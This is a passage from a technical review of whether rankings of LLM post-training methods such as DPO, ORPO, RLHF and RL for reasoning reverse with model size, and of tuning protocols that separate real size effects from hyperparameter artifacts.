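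| | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.11 → 74.35 | 80.50 → 79.30 | 67.75 → 67.40 | 71.80 → 71.53 |
| IPO | 71.30 → 72.92 | 80.40 → 79.50 | 65.49 → 65.52 | 71.70 → 71.20 |
| SimPO | 85.32 → 85.90 | 89.30 → 89.30 | 61.06 → 64.99 | 70.84 → 63.10 |

(A Mixtral model judged the answers, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Gorbatovski and colleagues.)

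BCR raised the score in five of the twelve cases and lowered it in six. The BCR versions also had five budget values to search, which gave them up to five times as many configurations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that BCR doesn't improve scores much, but they argue that it lets the model reach the same score with a smaller fall in the probability of the preferred answers.

The same table contains a larger change in ranking, between two models of nearly the same size. Tuned SimPO beats tuned DPO by 12 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 8B but trails it by 7 with Mistral 7B. If the Llama model had been ten times larger, this would have looked like a reversal with size. So a study can't attribute a reversal to size if its small and large models come from different families, even when it tunes everything.

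The training data can also change the ranking. On the 8B Llama model, SimPO led CPO, a variant that adds the SFT loss to SimPO's loss, by 9 points when a reward model chose the preference pairs. When an 8B model chose the pairs through a series of head-to-head comparisons, CPO led by 16 points.

DPO kept its lead in a comparison on mathematical reasoning. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained Falcon2-11B on worked solutions from GSM8K. They made the rejected answers by replacing the digits in correct reasoning steps with random ones. On the test set, the SFT model scored 55.43%, DPO 58.91%, IPO 56.40%, ORPO 55.42% and KTO 54.59%. They concluded that IPO, ORPO and KTO did not improve on DPO even after extensive tuning of each.

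DPO was tuned much more thoroughly than IPO and KTO. Its search covered the optimizer, learning rate, warm-up, number of epochs and beta, and was done partly on a 7B Falcon model. The IPO and KTO searches varied only beta and kept DPO's learning rate of 8e-6 and its single epoch. KTO scored slightly below the untrained base model's 54.66%, so DPO's learning rate may not have suited KTO.

ORPO got its own learning rates, but only three were tried: 1e-8, 8e-8 and 8e-6. The last two are a hundredfold apart. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained an SFT model with the full ORPO loss, it did best at 1e-6, which lies in that gap and was the highest rate they tried in those runs. They trained all the parameters, while this comparison used LoRA, which usually needs higher rates. The search chose 1e-8 and the lowest weight on the preference loss. The model should hardly change at such a low rate,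 and ORPO's score is within 0.01 points of the SFT model's, so the result is almost no evidence of how well ORPO works.

Lahlou and colleagues also chose settings by accuracy on the test set, which favors whichever method gets the most trials. The test set has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. DPO's lead of 2.5 points over IPO is modest by comparison, and an ablation in the same paper gives 58.30% for what appears to be the same DPO setup. DPO may well be the better method here, but this comparison can't show whether its lead comes from the method or from the extra tuning it received.

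### PPO against DPO, and LoRA against full fine-tuning

Tuning can't settle part of the older dispute between DPO and PPO, because that part concerns what the losses reward. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model never gives the third, and the preference data favor the first over the second. DPO can then reach its lowest possible loss with a model that gives the first answer 10% of the time, the second never and the third 90% of the time. The loss compares only the first two answers, so it doesn't penalize giving the third. PPO avoids this because its KL penalty for giving the third answer is infinite.

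Changing beta doesn't help in this example, since the loss is zero at any beta. But real language models give every answer some probability, so the penalty is never infinite, and how far a model trained with DPO drifts toward untested answers depends on the learning rate, beta and training length. The example shows one way DPO can fail, but not at which model sizes it would.

The newer comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues does not answer this question, because it covers only methods that learn from a fixed set of preference pairs. A tuned comparison with PPO would also be harder to make fair. PPO adds a reward model, a KL coefficient and a clip range, so the same number of trials covers less of its search space.

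LoRA and full fine-tuning are easier to compare because they can share a loss and a dataset. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on difficult programming and math tasks. Such a comparison is fair only if each method has its own learning rate, because *LoRA Without Regret* and the Baseten sweep both found that LoRA needs a much higher one than full fine-tuning.

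The near miss comes from the Baseten experiments, where full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA up to 32B but looked worse at 80B until the researchers lowered its learning rate.

### Changes at one size and changes between sizes

The table separates the effect of retuning at one size from reversals between sizes. For a reversal, the question is whether retuning removes it.

| Comparison | Sizes | Effect of retuning at one size | Reversal between sizes |
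|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA variants and plain LoRA | 0.6B to 13B | Gaps shrank to under 2 points | None reported |
| ORPO and DPO | 3B and 8B | ORPO passed DPO at 8B | Small reversal after tuning, possibly spurious |
| BCR and standard losses | 7B and 8B | BCR's lead was close to zero | Not tested |
| DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO on math | 11B | DPO stayed ahead, with unequal searches | Not tested |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning | 0.6B to 80B | Gap at 80B shrank to 0.003 nats or less | Apparent reversal at 80B, removed by retuning |

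In two cases, the ranking reversed between model sizes. The reversal between ORPO and DPO appeared even though the researchers had tuned both methods at each size. Retuning removed only the reversal between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which nobody had published as a reversal, so it removed no published reversals. The table leaves out DPO against PPO because the example above doesn't involve a model.

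The count is low partly because most retuning studies compare default settings with tuned ones on only one model. Showing that a reversal is spurious requires running both a fixed recipe and a separate hyperparameter search at two or more sizes. The closest example elsewhere comes from pretraining, where Muon's advantage over MuonH on the largest model reversed once the researchers scaled MuonH's learning rate with model size.

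Lee et al. and Gorbatovski et al. already have much of what they would need for such a test. With scores for every configuration at each size, they could work out, without training another model, which method would have won under each shared recipe.

### Is needing less tuning an advantage?

People who propose new methods can reasonably reply that most users lack the resources for a hyperparameter search, so a method that works well without one is more useful to them than its tuned score suggests. On this view, performance at default settings is worth measuring in its own right. Chen and colleagues make a version of this argument for BCR, which they say is more stable across settings than the standard losses, particularly when the probability of the preferred answers has fallen only a little.

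The method that looks best can depend on whether methods are compared by their single best score or by the average of their three best configurations. Gorbatovski and colleagues reported both. The comparison here covers the pairwise methods on the 8B Llama model.

| Method | Best score | Average of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| IPO | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | 27.65 | 26.99 |
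| DPO | 26.82 | 26.16 |

ORPO has the highest peak but the lowest average, so it might suit someone with time for a full search. IPO would be better for someone who expects to get close to the best settings without finding them exactly. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that methods with a reference model, such as DPO and IPO, generally lost less quality when the settings were not optimal.

Whether PiSSA or plain LoRA is more robust to the choice of learning rate depends on which rates people are likely to try. On the 1B Gemma model at a batch size of 64, PiSSA's accuracy averaged 14.1% over all 12 learning rates, compared with 12.3% for LoRA, a much larger gap than the 0.2 points between their peaks. But over the five rates from 2e-4 to 2e-3, LoRA averaged 18.2% and PiSSA 17.1%.

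Much of PiSSA's advantage at low learning rates comes from its best rate being lower than LoRA's. If the usual default is 2e-5, PiSSA will look much better than LoRA, but simply raising LoRA's rate closes the gap. A method that is more robust to the choice of learning rate should do well over a wider range of rates. PiSSA's range is slightly wider, with four of the 12 rates reaching at least 18.5% accuracy, against three for LoRA.

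A method can also become less sensitive to one hyperparameter by adding another. BCR may make the learning rate less critical, but the user must choose a budget, for which Chen and colleagues searched five values. A fair test of robustness would count choosing the budget as part of the tuning effort.

A method that tolerates a poorly chosen learning rate may not cope better with a change of model size. On Llama 2 7B, PiSSA still scored 27.8% on math and 26.9% on code at a learning rate of 1.1e-3, while every other method fell to nearly zero on at least one of the tasks. This tolerance could help someone who copied too high a rate from a small model. But by the flip condition, it could also make PiSSA overtake a rival on the large model that would beat it if both were tuned. The comparison would then measure how well each method tolerates poor settings, and it would not show which is better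 at that size.

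## Are the best-known size reversals real?

There are three well-known claims that post-training works differently on small and large models: that instruction tuning helps only very large models, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes small models worse at general tasks, and that RL alone can't teach small models to reason. In all three cases, it is unclear how much of the reported difference came from the training settings. But small models have improved with instruction tuning and with RL on reasoning problems under other training recipes, so the first and third claims are wrong as general statements.

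### Instruction tuning and the FLAN models

Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions, such as "Translate this sentence to French". The aim is a model that can also do tasks it never trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues tested this on five sizes of Google's LaMDA-PT model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They trained on about 40 tasks and held out three other kinds: factual questions, commonsense reasoning, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Instruction tuning clearly raised scores on the held-out tasks at 68B and 137B, but lowered them at 422M, 2B and 8B. This is a reversal of the second form, and the sign changes somewhere between 8B and 68B.

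The researchers suggested, as a possible explanation, that learning 40 tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

The paper gives one configuration for all models, with a learning rate of 3e-5, 30,000 steps and 8,192 tokens per batch, and describes no search at any size. The largest model has about 325 times as many parameters as the smallest. If all the extra parameters came from greater width, it would be 18 times as wide. The best learning rate for the smallest model would then be 1.25 times the best rate for the largest under Tinker's Qwen exponent, and 9.6 times under its Llama exponent. Real models also gain layers as they grow, so the true difference in width is smaller.

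A learning rate that is too low usually leaves a model close to where it started, which wouldn't explain a drop in performance. Overtraining is a more plausible explanation. The Baseten sweep found that a similar rate worked best for full fine-tuning, but its runs lasted about 300 steps or fewer, and longer runs usually need lower rates. After 30,000 steps, the small models may have forgotten general skills that the large ones kept. Wei and colleagues scored only the final checkpoint, so an earlier one might have shown a gain at 8B. This is a guess, but a few saved checkpoints of the 8B model would be enough to test it.

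The prompts also differed. The researchers tested the tuned models with instructions and the untuned models with prompts written for GPT-3, which read like text to be continued. This was reasonable, because the untuned model scored near zero on most text-generation tasks when given instructions. But it meant that a small model that had only partly learned to follow instructions could score below its untuned version without having lost any ability.

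The model size at which the effect of instruction tuning changes sign also depends on which tasks are held out. Even at 137B, instruction tuning beat the untuned model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution. The size experiment used one set of held-out tasks, and the researchers wrote that they would ideally have averaged over several.

There is also reason to expect a real effect of size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the untuned 137B model scored 18.4 with no examples in the prompt and 55.1 with ten. The instruction-tuned model scored 55.0 with no examples. Tuning raised the score about as much as ten examples did, which suggests it mostly helped the model use knowledge it already had. A small model knows less, so it has less to gain from tuning.

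### Smaller models that gained from instruction tuning

Other projects got gains at smaller sizes. T0, which Sanh and colleagues trained in 2021, improved on unseen tasks at 11B. That doesn't directly contradict the FLAN result, because Wei and colleagues didn't test any sizes between 8B and 68B. Google's Flan-T5 family, released in 2022, is a stronger counterexample. Its models range from 80M to 11B, and instruction tuning improved the small ones too. The same project also tuned Google's PaLM models, and the 8B one improved.

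The recipes differ in much more than their settings.

| | FLAN size experiment | T0 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 422M to 137B | 11B | 80M to 11B |
| Model type | Decoder-only | Encoder–decoder | Encoder–decoder |
| Pretraining task | Predict the next word | Fill in missing passages, then predict the next word | Fill in missing passages |
| Training tasks | About 40 | A different mixture | More than 1,800 |
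| Instructions | Up to ten short templates per dataset | More diverse, according to its developers | Also worked examples and step-by-step reasoning |

A decoder-only model uses one network to continue a text, while an encoder–decoder model processes the input with one network and generates the answer with another. The pretraining text and the prompts for the untuned models also differed. The 8B PaLM model is the closest match to the 8B LaMDA-PT model because both are decoder-only, but the tasks, instructions and pretraining data still differ, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

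Work on a smaller model is also evidence against the capacity explanation. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which BART, a 140M model, learned from instructions and improved on unseen tasks, although it saw a few examples of each new task in its prompt. If 40 tasks used up an 8B model's capacity, a 140M model should have had none left to generalize.

Instruction tuning hurt the small LaMDA-PT models under that recipe, but later results show that it doesn't have to hurt models of 8B parameters or fewer. These papers don't show whether a different learning rate or shorter training would have prevented the drop in performance, or whether the newer data and instructions were necessary.

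### RLHF and general ability

RLHF is RL in which the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied it to Anthropic models with 13M to 52B parameters. With no examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered small models' average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding, but raised it for the 13B and 52B models. They called the loss an "alignment tax" and the gain an "alignment bonus", and warned that alignment research on small models alone could mislead people about large ones.

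The gain from RLHF in the larger models depends on how they are tested. When the prompts included worked examples, the 13B and 52B models scored about the same as before RLHF, so there was no reversal. TriviaQA scores fell even at the largest sizes. Ratings from people who chatted with the models showed no reversal either, since RLHF improved them even for models less than one-fiftieth the size of the 52B model.

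Bai and colleagues used one set of values across sizes:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 × the pretraining learning rate |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 |
| Clip range | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch of answers | 1 |
| Longest answer | 128 tokens |

The learning rate was a fixed fraction of the pretraining learning rate, so it differed between model sizes only if the pretraining rate did. The researchers ran "a variety of hyperparameter scans" before settling on these values, but called the scans rudimentary and expected better results with more experience.

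The KL coefficient was so low that it hardly restrained any model. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, which made the penalty less than 0.1 points of reward. On Bai and colleagues' reward scale, a difference of 0.1 means that people should prefer the better answer about 52.5% of the time. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. In the Pythia experiments described earlier, small models drifted further from the reference model than large ones under shared settings. If the same happened here, the small models could have lost more of their general ability, and a higher coefficient might have protected them. But the InstructGPT team found that a coefficient of 2 didn't prevent losses at 1.3B.

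Small models were also harder to train stably. In related runs that tested how reliable the reward models were, Bai and colleagues stopped some early because they had become unstable. They report that more passes over each batch of answers usually made training more stable. They used two passes in those tests and four for their final models, but only one in the main comparison of sizes. A tuned comparison would give the small models as many passes as they needed.

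Retuning might not fix two other problems. Nearly all of the preference data came from conversations with 52B models, so the reward model had to score small models' answers that were unlike most of its training data. The researchers also measured the change from the original pretrained model, which includes the effect of the context distillation each model went through before RLHF. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a long prompt describing a helpful assistant preceded every conversation, and the training targets came from a 52B model. Part of the small models' performance drop may therefore come from distillation.

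An earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), shows that the group knew settings could distort a trend with size. When a 52B reward model's pretraining loss fell off the trend, the paper listed poor hyperparameters as one of three possible causes. It also reports that the formatting of Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, greatly changed scores. Lambada is one of the seven tests in the RLHF average.

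Other training recipes gave different results, but they don't settle whether the reversals are real. OpenAI reduced the loss of general ability by mixing pretraining text into RL, which Anthropic didn't do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes RLHF as a "low-tax" technique, meaning that it causes little loss of general ability, and reports that it made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. In the EvoLM experiments, changing only the pretraining data could determine whether RL helped a 1B model.

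*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. It compares base and post-trained models on tasks that include tool use, and measures coverage, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in several attempts. At 3–4B parameters, post-training increased coverage, mainly by teaching basic skills such as writing a well-formed tool call. At the largest sizes it reduced coverage, because models became more reliable on some tasks but stopped solving others. The models came from several families, so the comparison doesn't isolate size, and it uses a different kind of test from Anthropic's.

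It is also unclear whether Anthropic's reversal is real. It plausibly is, because larger models tend to forget less when they learn something new, which is the explanation Bai and colleagues favored. But the small models trained under a shared recipe that was unstable for some of them, and the study can't separate the effect of that instability from the effect of size. The most useful follow-up would be to retrain one small model from its context-distilled checkpoint with several learning rates, KL coefficients and numbers of passes.

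### Reasoning from RL alone

The view that small models can't learn to reason through RL comes largely from readings of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained a 671B model called R1-Zero with GRPO and no SFT, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also made smaller reasoning models by distillation, which here means SFT on answers from the larger R1 model.

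The main comparison on a smaller model was at 32B. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, reports that the distilled 32B model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and a 32B model trained with large-scale RL scored 47.0%. The gap is about eight of the competition's 30 problems.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from the success of distillation that small models "lack the capacity to discover reasoning strategies" through RL. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes a more careful claim, that the distilled models did better than the smaller models DeepSeek itself tried to train with RL.

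That finding is not a reversal between two methods, because DeepSeek couldn't compare them at 671B. Distillation needs a stronger teacher, and DeepSeek had none for a model that size. At 32B, distillation also had the advantage of learning from the output of a model 20 times as large, while RL had only a check on whether each answer was correct.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation for the reversals that doesn't depend on hyperparameters. It compares a 7B mathematics model with versions of it trained by RL and by distillation from R1, giving each up to 256 attempts at a problem. The RL-trained model stayed within the range of problems the original could solve, while the distilled model went beyond it. If RL mainly makes a model more consistent at what it can already do, a weaker starting model will end up weaker, even with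 well-tuned hyperparameters.

### Small models can gain from RL

Other researchers have improved small models with RL. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) used RL without SFT on ten base models, including every Qwen2.5 size from 0.5B to 32B and models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. It reports large accuracy gains in most cases and the first observations of self-correction (DeepSeek's "aha moment") in small models outside the Qwen family. RL on mathematics problems also improved the EvoLM team's 1B models.

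These results disprove the claim that small models can't benefit, since one success is enough to do so, whether or not the experimenters used the same settings for every model size. Shared settings would matter when estimating how much more large models gain than small ones.

Final scores can't show whether the best-known size reversals are real. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports the accuracy of RL-trained Qwen2.5 models on held-out mathematics problems.

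| Model size | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on the base model | 7.0% | 11.6% | 18.2% | 33.8% | 45.0% | 54.0% | 60.7% |
| RL on the instruction-tuned model | 7.8% | 13.8% | 21.6% | 38.0% | 48.8% | 59.0% | 61.7% |

Accuracy rises with each increase in model size, and there is no size at which training suddenly starts to work. But larger models would have scored higher before RL too, so the table doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from RL.

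### How RL settings can make a small model look incapable

The "capacity to discover" in the strong version of the claim depends partly on the experimenter's choices. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every sampled answer is wrong, and R1-Zero drew 16 answers per problem. The table shows how often at least one of the 16 would be correct, assuming all problems are equally hard for the model.

| Chance of solving a problem in one attempt | Problems with at least one correct answer in 16 | Answers needed to match the first row |
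|---|---|---|
| 15.6% (R1-Zero's starting score on AIME 2024) | 93% | 16 |
| 2% | 28% | 134 |
| 0.5% | 8% | 541 |

A small model that solves 0.5% of the problems would learn nothing from 92% of them. An experimenter who copied R1-Zero's problems and group size might conclude that the model can't explore, even though it could have learned from easier problems. *SimpleRL-Zoo* credits part of its success to controlling the difficulty of the training problems and adjusting the reward for correct formatting.

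The clip range is another setting that may not carry over between model sizes. R1's first RL stage used a clip range of 10, far above PPO's usual 0.2, with a learning rate of 3e-6 and a KL coefficient of 0.001. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a lower clip range cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable. In the Qwen3 experiments above, the best clip range seemed to differ even between 4B and 8B. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes the 32B experiment as the same large-scale RL, so if DeepSeek also reused these settings, the 47.0% may understate what RL can do at that size.

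The strong claim that pure RL fails on small models is false. Distillation's lead over RL is probably real, because the gap at 32B is large and has an explanation that doesn't depend on tuning. It is unclear how much of that gap came from the hyperparameter settings. A fair test would tune the learning rate, clip range, group size and problem difficulty separately for the 32B model.

### Has anyone traced a reversal to settings?

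A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that tuned standard post-training methods at every model size and then attributed a published reversal to the hyperparameter settings. One search can easily miss such a paper, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

The nearest match is *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which trains a small adapter on a model's internal representations to make the model more honest. Its default settings, including a learning rate of 1e-3 and 30 epochs, worked on models up to 4B parameters. Above that size, results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the method often failed completely. The researchers then searched for better settings on three larger models and compared the method with prompting the model to be honest.

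| Model | *AntiPaSTO* | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.9 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 25.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 19.9 |

After the search, the apparent size limit disappeared at 12B and 14B. The method still lost on the 8B Llama model, which is smaller than the two on which it won, and the researchers suspected a cause specific to that model. The evidence is only exploratory, because a search that keeps the best run will find some successes by luck when results depend heavily on the starting weights. Repeated runs of the winning settings would show how many of the gains are reproducible.

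A pretraining study shows that careful tuning on the small model can't prevent the problem. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) varied how many times a model reads the same data. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 for a 35M model, but for an 80M model 24 was better by 0.139 nats. Suppose that setting *b* beats setting *a* by a margin *m* on the small model, and let δ be the change in each setting's loss from the small model to the large one. The advantage of *a* on the large model is then

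δ(b) − δ(a) − m

A longer search on the small model measures *m* more precisely but gives no information about δ. The ranking reverses whenever the difference between the two changes exceeds *m*, so only runs at a larger size can reveal a reversal.

Li makes the broadest recent claim about reversals in post-training, based on about 240 runs comparing eight algorithms on Qwen2.5 models at four sizes up to 7B. The rankings changed with model size, task, and how strictly the scoring matched answers. The choice among DPO-style losses changed scores by only about 1 point, similar to the variation between seeds described earlier, so some reversals among those losses could be chance. One RL algorithm is also missing at 3B and 7B because it needed two GPUs per run. Li concludes that researchers should study how algorithms, size and task interact. Tuning each algorithm at each size would show which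 of those interactions remain.

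## Which tests separate a real size effect from a tuning artifact?

A reversal is real if it remains after each method gets its own hyperparameter search at each model size. Showing this takes many training runs, but most of the useful tests are different analyses of the same runs.

### Scientific, nuisance and fixed settings

The protocol starts from the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), a guide to training neural networks. Its chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance* divides the settings in an experiment into three groups. The table applies these groups to a comparison of DPO and ORPO at several model sizes.

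| Group | Role | In this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | The experiment measures its effect | Method, model size |
| Nuisance | The experimenter must re-optimize it for each method and size | Learning rate, DPO's beta, ORPO's weight on the preference loss |
| Fixed | It stays constant, so the conclusions may hold only at that value | Dataset, batch size, number of epochs |

A fixed-recipe comparison holds the learning rate and beta constant, although they are nuisance settings. Google warns that fixing a nuisance setting does more damage the more that setting interacts with whatever the experiment compares. Its example is weight decay, whose best value usually depends on model size.

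Tuning every hyperparameter isn't practical. Three values each of learning rate, beta, batch size and epochs make 81 configurations for every method at every model size. On a limited budget, tuning more hyperparameters raises the risk of tuning all of them badly. A reasonable compromise is to tune the learning rate and beta, fix the rest, and limit the conclusion to the batch size and number of epochs used. Google's tuning playbook assumes supervised learning or something similar, so applying its advice to RL is an extrapolation.

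### Give each method an equal search at every size

If each method gets the same number of tuning trials, a win can't be due to extra tuning. The search ranges can differ. Choi and colleagues chose a range for each optimizer from a first round of wide searches, then gave each the same number of trials (10, 50 or 100, depending on the task). They counted only trials that finished without diverging, so an unstable optimizer could use more computing power than a stable one. A comparison meant to equalize computing power should count the failed runs too.

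When one method contains another as a special case, comparing them can reveal a poor hyperparameter search. Adam with a very large epsilon behaves like the simpler momentum optimizer, so well-tuned Adam can't do worse than momentum. Adam did worse on an image task in an earlier benchmark that tuned only the learning rate, but came out ahead when Choi and colleagues tuned the other settings as well. Tuning doesn't always erase differences. On one language-modeling task, tuned Adam needed only 60% as many steps as tuned momentum to reach the target error.

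The same check applies to post-training. BCR, the penalty described earlier, has no effect if its budget is large enough, so a well-tuned loss with BCR can't do worse than the same loss without it. Yet adding BCR lowered six of the twelve published scores, one of them by 7.7 points. The search may have covered too few budgets, the scores may be noisy, or the researchers may have selected configurations by a different score. Whatever the cause, these drops are weak evidence about BCR itself.

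### Extend the range when the winner is at its edge

If the best configuration is at the edge of the search range, the experimenter should add values beyond it until the score falls, so that the ranking doesn't depend on where the search stopped. The exception is when every run above some learning rate diverges and the best runs are just below it. Trying higher rates won't help then, and Google suggests that the model may have a stability problem that keeps it from using them.

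The best hyperparameter value can be far from the default. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) kept raising the search range for Adam's epsilon until performance began to fall. They ended with a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹², compared with the usual default of 10⁻⁸.

In a grid of three learning rates and three betas, eight of the nine configurations are at an edge, so the best one will probably be at an edge too. Nine scattered points, each with its own learning rate and beta, are better because at most four of them can have the highest or lowest value of either setting. They also test nine learning rates instead of three.

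The spacing between the tested learning rates also matters. If they are a factor of three apart, the best rate is at most 0.24 decades from a tested one. In the quadratic model from earlier, method B, with a sensitivity of 10, then loses up to 0.6 points, and method A, with a sensitivity of 5, loses up to 0.3. Three such rates span a factor of nine, slightly less than the tenfold gap between the two sizes' best rates in that model's worked example.

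### Change the setting at one size

Before running a full search, an experimenter can vary the learning rate at a single model size and see whether the ranking of methods changes. If it does, a reversal between sizes at a shared learning rate is weak evidence of a size effect, because the learning rate alone can change the ranking.

Cooper and colleagues reran the older image-classification comparison in which Adam had lost to simpler optimizers. Like Choi and colleagues, they found that Adam's deficit disappeared once the search included epsilon. Their first search varied only the learning rate, and its error bars were small enough to make the deficit look statistically significant. But those error bars measured variation between runs, not the effect of the chosen search range.

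*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) varied one hyperparameter at a time for three tuned pretraining optimizers on a 520M model. Moving a single hyperparameter away from its best value was enough to change the optimizers' ranking.

The test can also support a reversal. If A beats B at every tested learning rate on the large model, and B beats A at every tested rate on the small one, the ranking also reverses when each method uses its best tested rate for each model. This reasoning works only for a setting that means the same thing in both methods, and only within the tested range.

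Cooper and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a conclusion depends on the search. They imagine a demon with limited computing time who picks the search ranges and random seeds and can throw away results. A procedure is deceptive if the demon could use it to reach either of two opposite conclusions. To defend against this, they run a large random search, split the trials into groups, draw a conclusion from each group separately, and accept it only if it is the same for every group. They prove the number of groups needs to grow only with the square root of the demon's computing time, provided the search ranges the demon can pick aren't too different from one another.

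One experiment used a relaxed version of the rule and drew 10,000 random subsets from 200 trials per optimizer. About 79% of the subsets contradicted the claim that plain gradient descent beats Adam. That was enough for a conclusion if 75% agreement was required, but not 80%.

The same idea works on a finished comparison of post-training methods. The experimenter can repeatedly draw five of the nine configurations for each method and size, pick the best, and count how often the reversal appears. This takes no new training, but it can't detect a search range that misses the best value, because every subset comes from that same range.

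### Apply each size's winner to the other sizes

Applying each model size's best recipe to the other size shows whether a shared recipe could have created the reversal. In the earlier worked example, the best learning rate was 4e-6 for the small model and 4e-7 for the large one. The table gives the scores of A and B under each size's recipe.

| Learning rate chosen on | Small model, A | Small model, B | Large model, A | Large model, B |
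|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (4e-6) | 50 | 52 | 55 | 52 |
| Large model (4e-7) | 45 | 42 | 60 | 62 |
| Each model separately | 50 | 52 | 60 | 62 |

Method A looks better suited to large models when both sizes use the small model's recipe, but better suited to small models when both use the large model's. The direction of the reversal depends on which model the recipe came from, so the reversal can't be a property of model size.

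For each method, the experimenter should publish a matrix of transfer regrets, with a row for each model size a configuration was tuned on and a column for each size it was applied to. The matrix should give regret in points as well as in scaled form, because scaling divides by a different spread for each method, and whether the ranking of methods flips depends on the points lost.

The matrix needs no extra runs if every size uses the same set of configurations. A winning configuration from outside that set needs new runs at the other sizes.

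### Plot the best score against the number of trials

A ranking can depend on how many configurations the experimenter tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. Their estimate for n trials is

expected best = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of trials that scored at or below v, or strictly below it. The first term is the chance that all n trials score at most v, so the difference between the two terms is the chance that the best of them is exactly v. The formula uses scores from a random search that the experimenter has already run.

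"Show Your Work: Improved Reporting of Experimental Results" compared logistic regression with a small neural network on a sentiment task, using 50 random hyperparameter trials for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to about 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher score with more. A second comparison, on another task, measured the budget in training time and tested three ways of representing words. Simple word vectors did best with under 2 hours, a frozen pretrained language model with between about 6 hours and a day, and a fine-tuned version of the same model with about 10 days. An earlier study had concluded that the frozen model was better, but that is true only for the middle budget.

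*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) notes that a researcher with a small tuning budget may conclude that a smaller model beats a larger one, and with a bigger budget may conclude the opposite.

A made-up example shows how this can produce a false reversal between methods. Suppose that, on both the small and large models, nine configurations of method A score 52, 53 and so on up to 60, and nine configurations of method B score 40, 44, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 62. The table gives each method's expected best score when the experimenter tries a random selection of its nine configurations.

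| Configurations tried | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 57.7 |
| 5 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| 9 | 60.0 | 62.0 |

(These figures assume that no configuration comes up twice. The formula from Dodge and colleagues allows repeats, so it gives slightly lower values.)

If an experimenter tries all nine settings on the small model but only three on the large one, B will lead by 2 points on the small model and A will lead by an average of 0.8 points on the large one. Model size has no effect in this example, and the reversal is caused entirely by the smaller search. The shrinking DPO searches for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, described earlier, are vulnerable to this problem.

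Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported everything the team recommends. Plotting the curve requires no extra runs once the search is finished, but the experimenter has to keep the score of every configuration tried.

### Repeat the runs with several seeds

Google distinguishes trial variance, the variation between runs of the same configuration with different seeds, from study variance, the variation between repeats of the whole search, which may pick a different winner. Running several seeds per configuration measures trial variance directly, and resampling those runs gives a rough idea of study variance.

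Selecting the best configuration also inflates its score. If nine configurations are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of s, the best of nine single runs will average about 1.5s above their true score. At the noise levels that Li measured for DPO on school math problems, a method that does nothing would seem, after this selection, to beat its starting checkpoint by 0.9 points at 1.5B and 3.0 at 3B. An experimenter could mistake this difference for evidence that the method helps larger models more.

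Averaging three seeds before selecting reduces the inflation to 0.5 and 1.7 points. The experimenter can remove the rest by choosing the winner on some seeds and reporting its score on the others. With three seeds, that means selecting on two, scoring on the third, and rotating through the three possible splits.

### Estimate the interaction between method and size

Once each method has a tuned score at each size, the question is whether the gap between methods changes. The interaction measures that change:

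interaction = (A − B on the large model) − (A − B on the small model)

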